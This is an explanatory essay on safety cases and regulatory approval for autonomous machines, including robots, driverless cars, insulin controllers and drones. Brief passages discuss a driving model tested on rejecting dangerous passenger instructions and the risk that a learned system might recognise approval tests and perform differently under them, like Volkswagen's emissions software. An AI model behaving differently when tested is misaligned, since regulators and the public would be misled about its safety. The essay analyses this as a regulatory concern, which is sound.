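A short calculation links goals 1.1 and 1.2 to goal 1. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, during which it travels 0.4 metres. It then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops after another 0.8 seconds and 0.8 metres. In that one second, the person walks 1.6 metres. Together they cover 2.8 metres, so the robot stops with 20 centimetres to spare.

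Now suppose that cleaners mop the aisles every night while the robot works. Hawkins and colleagues mention that wet floors can weaken a robot's braking. If braking falls by half, the robot needs 1.8 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 2 metres and the person could walk 2.9 metres towards it, but they started only 3 metres apart. The robot hits the person while still moving at about 1.1 metres per second.

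Goal 1.2 is false on a wet floor, so goal 1 and the top goal are also false. A reviewer who checked only the test log and the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, because both are correct.

The company could repair the case by limiting the robot to 1.3 metres per second, a speed at which it would stop in time even on the wet floor. The company would then need a new log of stops on wet floors. It could instead keep the robot out of wet aisles, but then it would need evidence that the robot or a person reliably identifies which aisles are wet.

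A large case has many such weak points. If a top claim needs ten independent assumptions to hold, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 90 per cent. With 100 assumptions, it is about 37 per cent. In practice, some false assumptions do little harm and some protections overlap, but a longer argument does not necessarily make a case stronger.

### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083, SACE and AMLAS

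Several documents set out what a safety case for an autonomous machine should contain. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) compare two of them and argue that companies should use them together. The University of York publishes the other two in the table, SACE and AMLAS, as free guidance.

| Document | Subject | Main requirement |
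|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | An autonomous vehicle with its infrastructure and the company's processes | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that also covers software tools and safety culture |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems | Safety built into design, risk criteria, tests at several levels, and monitoring after release |
| SACE | Any autonomous system in a complex environment, up to deployment | Eight stages of work, each with a GSN template to fill in |
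| AMLAS | A single learned component | An argument covering its requirements, data, training, testing and installation |

UL 4600 lists the topics a company's argument has to cover but does not set a pass mark for the vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 follows the order of engineering work more closely, from design to operation. A safety case under it has to show acceptable safety for a particular feature in a particular environment, so a case for motorway driving would not cover city streets.

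SACE and AMLAS are used together. For the warehouse robot, SACE would produce the requirement to detect anyone within 3 metres. If the detector is a neural network, AMLAS would then guide the argument that its training data included enough examples of people crouching, carrying boxes or standing half behind a shelf. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, York engineers McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues say that existing safety processes still apply but need extra methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

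### The eight stages of SACE

Engineers repeat the stages as they learn more, since a discovery during design can reveal a hazard that nobody had listed.

1. **Operating context.** The team describes what the robot does by itself, where it works and what happens there. If people load its bins by hand, for example, loading is outside its autonomous capability.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** The team finds each point where the robot makes a decision and compares what is really there with what the robot believes. With a person in the path, the options are to continue, slow down, steer around or stop. If the robot does not know about her, it cannot choose to steer around her.
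3. **Safe operating concept.** The team writes requirements for the whole robot, such as stopping before it reaches a person. It may also define a reduced domain for use after a failure, such as a lower top speed if the long-range sensor breaks.
4. **Safety requirements.** Engineers divide these requirements among the parts. The 0.2-second reaction time might become 0.05 seconds for the lidar, 0.1 for the software and 0.05 for the brake signal. They have to show that the smaller requirements together preserve the purpose of the original.
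5. **Design.** Engineers justify the main choices, including backup parts and run-time monitors, and somebody who did not produce the design reviews it.
6. **Hazardous failures.** The team goes through the design with prompt words. "Less" might suggest that the detector finds two people when there are three, and "erroneous but credible" suggests a false reading that looks normal.
7. **Operation outside the context.** The team shows that the robot recognises when it is leaving its intended conditions and what it does then.
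8. **Verification.** Engineers test the requirements, prove them mathematically, or both. They also justify why the tests are sufficient and why the test site or simulator resembles the real warehouse.

SACE gives the company at least three chances to discover the wet floor. It could appear in the description of the building, in the list of hazardous scenarios, or when someone asks what happens if the brakes do "less" than intended. But each depends on someone involved knowing that cleaners mop at night, because the stages only organise what people already know about the warehouse.

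SACE also covers only one machine at a time, and only up to deployment. It would not by itself address a fleet that blocks a city's junctions during a power cut. Most importantly, it relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" that somebody else has already settled.

### Three ways to define "safe enough"

One common criterion, especially in Britain, is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company has to keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

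Suppose a second sensor would cost £60,000 for the warehouse's whole fleet. Over the robots' lifetime, it would prevent 0.2 serious injuries on average, and the company values preventing one at £200,000, so the benefit is £40,000. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but under ALARP the company should still fit it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the sensor cost £600,000, the company could probably refuse. No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion, so cases between these two are open to dispute.

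ALARP also needs an upper limit, because a machine could still be very dangerous after every affordable improvement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that workers should not normally face a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, or members of the public a risk above 1 in 10,000.

A second approach compares the machine with a person. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won majority support. The choice matters because the average driver is a lower standard than a competent one, since the average includes drunk drivers.

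The third approach requires a net reduction in harm. A machine passes if it injures fewer people than what it replaces, even if it sometimes makes mistakes that no careful person would make.

Waymo's driverless taxis show that these approaches can give very different results. The taxis have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which supports a claim of net risk reduction on the streets where they have driven. But they have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, so in those situations they fell short of the standard of a competent and careful driver. A safety case based only on the claim "safer than human drivers" would omit this failure.

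### When the average hides a group

Another weakness of net reduction is that it adds everyone's injuries together. Suppose a city replaces some human-driven taxis with robotaxis and compares injuries over the same distance.

| People injured | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 70 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 14 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Robotaxis could reduce total injuries by 40 per cent but increase injuries to cyclists by 60 per cent, for example if they brake very well for other vehicles but pass too close to bicycles. Most of the benefit would go to people in cars, while cyclists, who may never use a robotaxi, would face more danger.

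A defender of the service could reply that withdrawing it would leave 40 more people injured each year. That is a serious argument if withdrawal is the only alternative, but the company can usually change how its cars pass cyclists, or keep the cars off narrow streets until it does.

An increased risk to one group is also hard to detect in practice. If the risk to cyclists had not changed, chance alone would produce 16 or more injuries about 5 per cent of the time. For a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, a rise from one injury to three would be even weaker evidence. If a company checks 20 groups, it should also expect one to look worse by chance. Separate claims for each group therefore need evidence beyond crash counts, such as how closely the cars pass cyclists and how often the detector misses wheelchairs.

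Hawkins and colleagues describe a proposal to judge cars on specific scenarios instead of overall averages, partly to share the risk more fairly. They also point out that the people who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it. Engineers decide whether a car's behaviour is acceptable, but passengers, pedestrians and cyclists get hurt if the engineers are wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

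On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, severely criticised that safety case. According to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

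Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

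The Nimrod case was very badly done, and Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases. These included impenetrable length, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that checked the process instead of the substance. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash similarly said that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

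The deeper objection is that a safety case starts from its conclusion. Its top goal states that the machine is safe, and its authors, who usually want approval, then look for support for that claim. Haddon-Cave warns that this can make GSN a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that diagrams several yards long give false comfort. A plain list of unsolved problems might be more useful, though less impressive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports a related criticism, that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that having one can give false assurance.

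This objection applies strongly to autonomous machines. A company may be tempted to think its cars are "safe anyway" because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and few outsiders can check an argument about a large neural network. Newer tools could make the problem worse. *Understanding* (2026) warns that assurance practices may favour producing documents over supporting sound judgement. It borrows the idea of "epistemic debt" from AI-assisted programming, where a team can understand less of its software as the software becomes more capable.

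Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. For the warehouse robot, involving front-line staff would mean asking the night cleaners. In December 2009, the British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009) in *Nimrod Review*.

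### Making a case easier to prove wrong

One way to counter the bias towards "safe" is to record reasons why the case might be mistaken. Engineers call these reasons defeaters. They can attack the robot's case in different places:

- The claim may be false: "The robot took 1.8 seconds to stop near the loading door."
- The evidence may be unreliable: "The test timer started late."
- The reasoning may fail: "The log covers only dry floors, but the claim covers the whole warehouse."

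The team then has to answer each defeater or mark it as unresolved. An unresolved defeater about the Nimrod's hot pipes would have been harder to overlook than a risk listed deep in a long report, though officials signed that safety case with a large share of its risks still open.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage these objections, or defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes defeaters in a method for cars driven by end-to-end AI. It calls for automation because large cases are hard for engineers to maintain by hand and for specialists from different fields to follow. Researchers have also used language models to suggest defeaters. That could help a team that has run out of ideas, but generating hundreds of objections and answers would just add paperwork, and whether any objection led to a change in the machine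 is a better measure of progress.

Independent reviewers can help because they have less reason to want the case to succeed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a high-risk design may need to come from another organisation, while reviewers of a lower-risk design can come from elsewhere in the same organisation. But an independent reviewer who never visits the warehouse at night may approve the robot's case as readily as the people who wrote it.

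After release, safety performance indicators test particular claims in the safety case by comparing measurements with thresholds. For goal 1.2, the company could count every stop that takes more than 1 second. If its fleet makes 5,000 stops a day and 1 per cent of them are slow because the floor is wet, the robots would record about 50 slow stops on the first day, most of them probably with nobody at risk. The company could then slow the robots down before they hurt anyone.

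This is the strongest reply to the Nimrod criticism, because ordinary operation can show that the safety case is wrong. But an indicator covers only what somebody chose to measure. If the lidar misses a person, the robot does not stop at all, so the count of slow stops stays at zero. The company would need another indicator for missed people, perhaps using cameras on the warehouse ceiling.

Some researchers want to update confidence in the case automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) builds on a form of logic that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it give

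belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. After the robot's 3,000 good test stops, belief in goal 1.2 is about 0.999. After the first day of operation, with 4,950 more good stops and 50 slow ones, it falls only to 0.994. This figure still looks excellent, even though every stop on a wet floor was too slow. To reveal this, the company would have to calculate separate opinions for wet and dry floors, which it would do only if it already suspected that the difference mattered. The method cites work by Herd and Burton on adding defeaters to such calculations, which could let one well-founded objection outweigh thousands of good stops.

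### Safety cases for large driving models

Vision-language-action models add a new kind of hazard to driving because they act on instructions in ordinary language. A passenger may tell the car to overtake, reverse or speed up at a dangerous moment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable GSN templates for this problem. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones.

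The researchers applied the templates to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator called CARLA.

1. They listed five things that SimLingo should do, including processing camera images correctly and rejecting dangerous instructions.
2. They combined these functions with nine situations, such as changing lanes, making a U-turn and reversing, and worked out what could go wrong in each.
3. They rated how severe, likely and controllable each danger was, and set safety goals for the most important ones.
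4. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis leaves these out.
5. They filled in the two templates and connected the lowest claims to evidence from SimLingo's existing documents.

The second template is a useful addition because a car that refused every instruction would pass the first one but might be dangerous, for example if it ignored a passenger who told it to stop.

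The safety case's evidence is much weaker than its structure. The top goal is to show that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context limits this to a simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real drivers and pedestrians react to the car and to each other. Yu and colleagues report no road tests and no new measurements of how often the model accepts a dangerous instruction. They justify accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points in the simulator, which concerns scoring more than safety.

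By the rule of three, a team would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the model accepts no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous instructions. Testing all nine situations separately would take about 27,000 trials. Somebody would also have to decide which instructions were dangerous, which depends on the scene as well as the words. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but potentially fatal if a child is behind the car.

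Rejecting an instruction correctly therefore depends on correct perception, and SimLingo's only sensor is a camera. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models can invent objects or misread traffic, leading to needless braking or missed pedestrians. They can also reach the right decision too late. A complete safety case would need evidence about these errors and delays, measured on the computer the car will use.

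Yu and colleagues plan to study other models and extend their templates to ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting inputs and uncertainty. The lack of this coverage is a major gap for a car that takes instructions from strangers, so the current work is better understood as an outline of what still has to be proved before any such car can be considered safe.

Lee and colleagues note that an outside supplier may change a large AI model without the company that uses it having any control over the change. If that happened to a driving model, the safety case would no longer describe the system in use. The company would need to freeze the version it uses, or repeat the affected tests before accepting a new one.

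### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has convincingly shown that safety cases work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* finds little empirical evidence that they do, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Sujan (2016) also cites studies that found a lack of evidence that they are effective as a regulatory tool.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) draws on work on healthcare to give two reasons for the uncertainty. Regulators mostly require safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there are few accidents to count. Industries also write safety cases so differently that a result from one industry may not apply to another.

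Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Acheampong and co-authors describe the evidence of improvement as largely anecdotal, and they used regression to study the industry's safety record from 1995 to 2011. Such a study can show whether accidents fell as the rules changed, but it is much harder to separate the effect of safety cases from that of new equipment, stricter inspections and the shock of the disaster.

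Ali's University of Hull thesis, however, found that introducing safety cases on six drilling rigs did not reduce the risk of major accidents or other incidents. Most people surveyed did not consider safety cases the most effective tool against major accidents, but they still thought rigs needed them. Six rigs are too few to show whether safety cases reduce rare accidents. If each rig had one serious accident every ten years, the six would have an average of three in five years. Halving the risk would reduce that to one or two, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

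Hospitals have had mixed experience with safety cases. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* reports that teams and senior leaders saw value in them. Teams dealt fairly easily with some of the risks they found, but others had causes beyond their control, and some hospitals could not resolve certain risks. The study recommends cautious use and rigorous evaluation before hospitals adopt safety cases more widely.

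A better test would be to require safety cases for a random selection of a company's projects, then compare how many serious design faults independent reviewers find in the projects with and without them. Faults are far more common than deaths, so a few dozen projects might be enough to detect a large effect. Reviewers could also plant known errors, such as leaving out tests on wet floors, and measure how often the teams in each group catch them.

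## What must be shown to regulators before the machine may act?

A company can write a safety case for its own use, but the law determines whether it also needs approval from outside the company. Regulators use three main arrangements, which differ in who must prove what, and when.

Under prior approval, nobody may sell or operate the machine until its maker convinces a regulator, or a body the regulator trusts, that it is safe enough. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the machine meets the published rules and starts selling it. The maker needs grounds for the declaration, but the regulator sees them only on request. Correction after harm puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and the machine stays in use until its maker recalls it or the regulator can show that it has a dangerous defect.

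Most sectors combine these arrangements, and all those in the table also allow authorities to act after harm.

| Sector | What has to happen before use | What the regulator sees beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop medical devices, US | FDA clears or approves the device | Risk analysis, test results and often clinical data |
| Cars, US | The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards | Usually no evidence unless it asks |
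| Driverless cars, type approval | An authority approves the vehicle type | Safety case, audits and tests |
| Driverless cars, Britain | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving | Safety evidence and the company responsible |
| Long-range drones, US (proposed) | The FAA accepts the maker's declaration and authorises the operator | The declaration and the operator's procedures |
| Medium-risk drones, Europe | An aviation authority authorises the operation | A risk assessment of that operation |
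| Machinery, EU | The maker assesses most machines itself; an outside body assesses self-evolving safety functions | Usually no evidence unless it asks |

### What FDA asks of closed-loop devices

In the United States, a company cannot sell an insulin pump that doses automatically until FDA has cleared or approved it. In a premarket notification, or 510(k), the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which must be based on evidence about the device itself. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

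In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA asks for a risk analysis that lists each hazardous situation, the harm it could cause and what the manufacturer did about it. The analysis covers hazards from the patient, the device and the user. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

The maker should describe how quickly the patient's body responds to the treatment, how much the response differs between people, and how it changes within one person. It should also consider disturbances such as meals, movement and other drugs, under both normal and worst-case conditions.

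These factors can combine. In the simple model of a delayed correction, the system overshoots if the correction rate multiplied by the delay exceeds about 0.37, and becomes unstable above 1.57. Suppose this product is 0.3 for a typical patient using a particular controller. In someone three times as sensitive to insulin, whose body also takes twice as long to absorb it, the product is 1.8. A test on typical patients would show smooth control, but this person's glucose would swing further each time. Real controllers adjust to the user's insulin needs, but the maker has to show that the adjustment covers such people.

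The device's maker has to consider noise, inaccurate sensors, lost communication, delays and pumps that deliver a different dose from the one commanded. If the maker builds in a sensor already on the market, the FDA recommends checking that sensor's recalls and injury reports. A company that wants to pair a new pump with the FreeStyle Libre 3 would therefore have to deal with the false low readings that led to the sensor's recall. The maker also needs a way to notice when a supplier changes a part.

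Simulation lets makers test dangerous combinations of conditions without a patient. FDA's guidance covers mathematical analysis, entirely virtual testing and hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real equipment treats a simulated patient. Since 2008, FDA has accepted a diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal trials of insulin controllers. Such a simulator can include hundreds of virtual patients, but it does not simulate a patient rolling onto the glucose sensor at night unless its programmers included that.

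In the guidance, FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises makers to discuss learned controllers with the agency. FDA has since published more general documents. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, it asks makers to describe their training and test data, report performance in different patient groups and plan for monitoring after release.

FDA's final guidance from December 2024 covers predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its glucose predictor every six months if each version passes fixed tests on data the predictor has never seen. It would not let the company extend the pump to patients outside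 its authorised use. Neither document is specific to closed loops, so makers and FDA still largely negotiate how much evidence a learned insulin controller needs.

### A car without a brake pedal

Tesla began charging passengers for rides in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that it met every applicable federal safety standard and needed no federal approval first. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening document for audit query AQ26002, estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. The audit focuses on the data behind the certification and on whether Tesla decided that some standards did not apply.

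A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA quotes the braking standard, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," and asks how a car without a pedal complies. It also asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did, removing them might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA also requests any evidence that the car fails a standard, including tests that Tesla considered invalid. A company officer must swear that the answers are complete and accurate.

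Tesla replied by an extended deadline of 30 October. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of its reply is one sentence calling the entire file confidential business information. Rivers reports no finding from NHTSA. The agency can read Tesla's reasoning, but passengers, rival companies and outside engineers cannot.

Amazon's Zoox has already had this dispute, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In 2022 Zoox itself certified its car, which has no manual controls. NHTSA questioned the certificate, and after about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption instead. It received one in the summer of 2026 and could then charge for rides, but the law limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. The Cybercab will have no such limit if Tesla's certificate stands.

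Tesla can reasonably reply that the standard is out of date, since a foot pedal protects nobody in a car with no driver. NHTSA seems to agree, as it is working on eight rule changes, including one on brake pedals. But it insists that existing standards remain in force until the rules change. EVwire reports that cars without pedals would still have to meet the same stopping distances, measured by different tests.

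The larger weakness is that the audit covers equipment, and the federal standards barely address how the software drives. The braking standard tests how well a car stops once the brakes are on, but the software in Tempe failed to apply them in time. A driverless car could meet every federal standard and still drive through a crowded crossing. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for driving behaviour, according to EVwire. Some states partly fill the gap by requiring permits, which they can suspend, as California did with Cruise's.

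For now, the main federal check on driving behaviour comes after release. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency had no reports of crashes or injuries. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. In a separate investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. Waymo's school bus recall also followed incidents on public streets.

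### Type approval and the UN rules

Under type approval, an authority or its appointed testers examine a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. These systems are too complex to approve on performance tests alone.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules intended to make safety requirements for driverless vehicles similar around the world. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The maker must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, record safety data and keep reporting on performance after release.

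Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, identifies the safety case as the draft's central element. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests to check the maker's claims. But the draft sets no numerical pass mark. It states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" without specifying how many test miles would show this, so two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

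The UN adopted two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One version, the global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It does not change national law by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it. It also fits poorly with US self-certification, because US law requires federal standards to be specific and objective so that a maker can tell whether its car passes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

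The other version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. It is still a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Mutual recognition spares a company from repeating its case in every country, but it also lets one lenient authority open many markets. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

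Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, the government must also authorise a vehicle as self-driving after type approval. To qualify, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In 2025, the government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

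British regulators would thus ask about a Cybercab's driving before it carried its first passenger under the full scheme. In Austin, NHTSA asked its questions afterwards, mostly about the vehicle's controls.

### Long-range drones

In the United States, companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight have mostly needed individual waivers or exemptions. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these with standard rules, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The maker would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, and the declaration would itself need the FAA's acceptance. The operator would need separate authorisation. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists training, record-keeping and cybersecurity among the operator's duties.

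The most disputed part of the Part 108 rule is who gives way. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. Exceptions would apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The requirement would make the drone's task easier, because a drone can detect an aircraft that is broadcasting much more reliably than one that is not.

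But the pilot then has to see the drone. The FAA has long told pilots to allow 12.5 seconds to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. If a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second meets a drone flying head-on at 25 metres per second, the pilot has to spot it about 940 metres away. At that distance, a drone 2 metres wide looks as big as a 2-millimetre bead held almost a metre from the eye, so a pilot could obey the rule in good faith and never see the drone.

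The FAA reopened public comments on this issue in January 2026. The final rule was due by 7 December, but *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under federal review the next day.

In Europe, what a drone operator must show depends on the individual operation. For flights too risky for the basic rules but not risky enough to need full aircraft certification, operators usually use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). It scores the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the population density, and separately rates the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two scores together give a level from I to VI, and each higher level requires better equipment, training and evidence.

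For example, a 2-metre drone might fly at 25 metres per second over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre and little other air traffic.

1. Its size, speed and surroundings give a ground risk score of 6, which leads to level V.
2. The operator adds a parachute and tests it well enough to earn one point off.
3. The score of 5 leads to level IV.

That one point matters because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has to certify the drone's design at level V, while level IV generally requires a lighter review. The method therefore rewards safer designs directly, but it also encourages operators to argue over single points. A standard rule like Part 108 leaves less room for argument and suits operators who want to repeat the same flight in hundreds of towns.

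### Machines that learn in European factories

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, often using standards such as those on the distance between robots and workers. They then attach the CE mark to declare that the product meets EU law.

Safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning are an exception, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess them before sale. The regulation also requires machines with these functions to stay within their defined task and space, allow somebody to correct them at any time, and record data on safety decisions.

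Whether a robot needs this outside assessment depends on whether its learned part performs a safety function. Suppose a neural network chooses how a robot arm grips boxes, and a conventional light curtain stops the arm when a person approaches. The network does not perform a safety function, so it does not trigger the requirement. If the maker removes the light curtain and relies on a self-evolving network to recognise people, that network does trigger it. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep a simple safeguard separate from a learned controller.

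The wording is less clear about a network that learns during development and never changes afterwards. A maker might argue that the exception does not cover such a network because it does not evolve in the factory. But it can miss a worker carrying a mattress just as easily as a network that keeps learning, which is a strong reason to apply the same scrutiny to both.

The EU AI Act of 2024 builds on product laws like this one. As adopted, it classes an AI safety component as high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment. The maker then has further duties on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping, which were originally due to apply from August 2027. The link between the laws has been under revision since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until as late as August 2028. Machine builders have argued that their own regulation should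 be enough, because two overlapping laws could make them document the same hazard twice. Their objection is reasonable where the requirements match, but the older machinery rules barely cover training data.

### Is prior approval worth the delay?

The main drawback of prior approval is delay. Zoox waited about four years between certifying its own vehicle and offering paid rides, though part of that time went to a dispute over which approval route applied. Tesla started immediately. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports that only seven drone operators hold the certificate that larger delivery services use to carry goods commercially. Waymo's cars, which needed no federal approval of their driving software, had driven 271 million miles by mid-2026.

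Delay can itself injure people if the machine is safer than what it would replace. Let *p* be the chance that a new system is dangerous, *b* the extra injury crashes it would cause each week, and *T* the weeks until a recall stops it. If the system is good, let *g* be the crashes it prevents each week and *D* the weeks that approval takes. An approval process that catches every dangerous system prevents more crashes than it causes if

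*p*·*b*·*T* > (1 − *p*)·*g*·*D*.

At Waymo's published injury rates, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would cause over the same distance. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about 15 more.

| Approval takes | A recall takes | Approval prevents more crashes if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 10 weeks | 68% |
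| 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 24% |
| 4 weeks | 52 weeks | 6% |

A slow approval process is hard to justify on these figures if recalls work quickly, but they do so only when failures are frequent and visible. A raised death rate could go unnoticed for a long time, and a faulty update to a whole fleet could do its damage before any recall. The calculation also counts only injuries, so it leaves out the objection that pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test.

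Prior approval cannot detect a slightly raised death rate either, but it lets a competent outsider read the design. Without any road testing, an engineer who reviewed Uber's software before the Tempe crash could have asked why it discarded an object's recorded path whenever it reclassified the object. Nobody can count how many accidents such questions prevent, because when a company fixes a flaw before release, there is no accident to record.

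That advantage disappears if the regulator doesn't understand the machine. The FAA left much of the detailed checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, then approved the aircraft, which later had two fatal crashes. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The approval itself did harm, because airlines and passengers took it as evidence that somebody had checked. Expertise is also a problem for Part 108. Ryan cites a US Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions.

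Another weakness of fixed tests is that software can recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only then. A learned driving system could do something similar without anyone intending it, if its developers trained it repeatedly on the approval scenarios. Regulators can reduce this risk by varying the tests and comparing the results with data from the road, which the UN rules' reporting requirements should provide.

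Updates are the hardest problem for prior approval, because the software in public use soon differs from the version the regulator examined. After software updates, Amazon's drones fell in Oregon and Waymo's cars began passing school buses. Requiring fresh approval for every change would catch some of these faults, but it would also delay repairs. Waymo installed its school bus fix in less than two weeks, and a six-week review would have kept the faulty software on the road longer. The FDA's change control plans offer a way to avoid this delay, because the regulator approves the tests in advance and the maker can then act quickly. For a driverless car, such a plan could allow map corrections after automatic checks, but require a new review when an update changes how the car predicts other people's movements.
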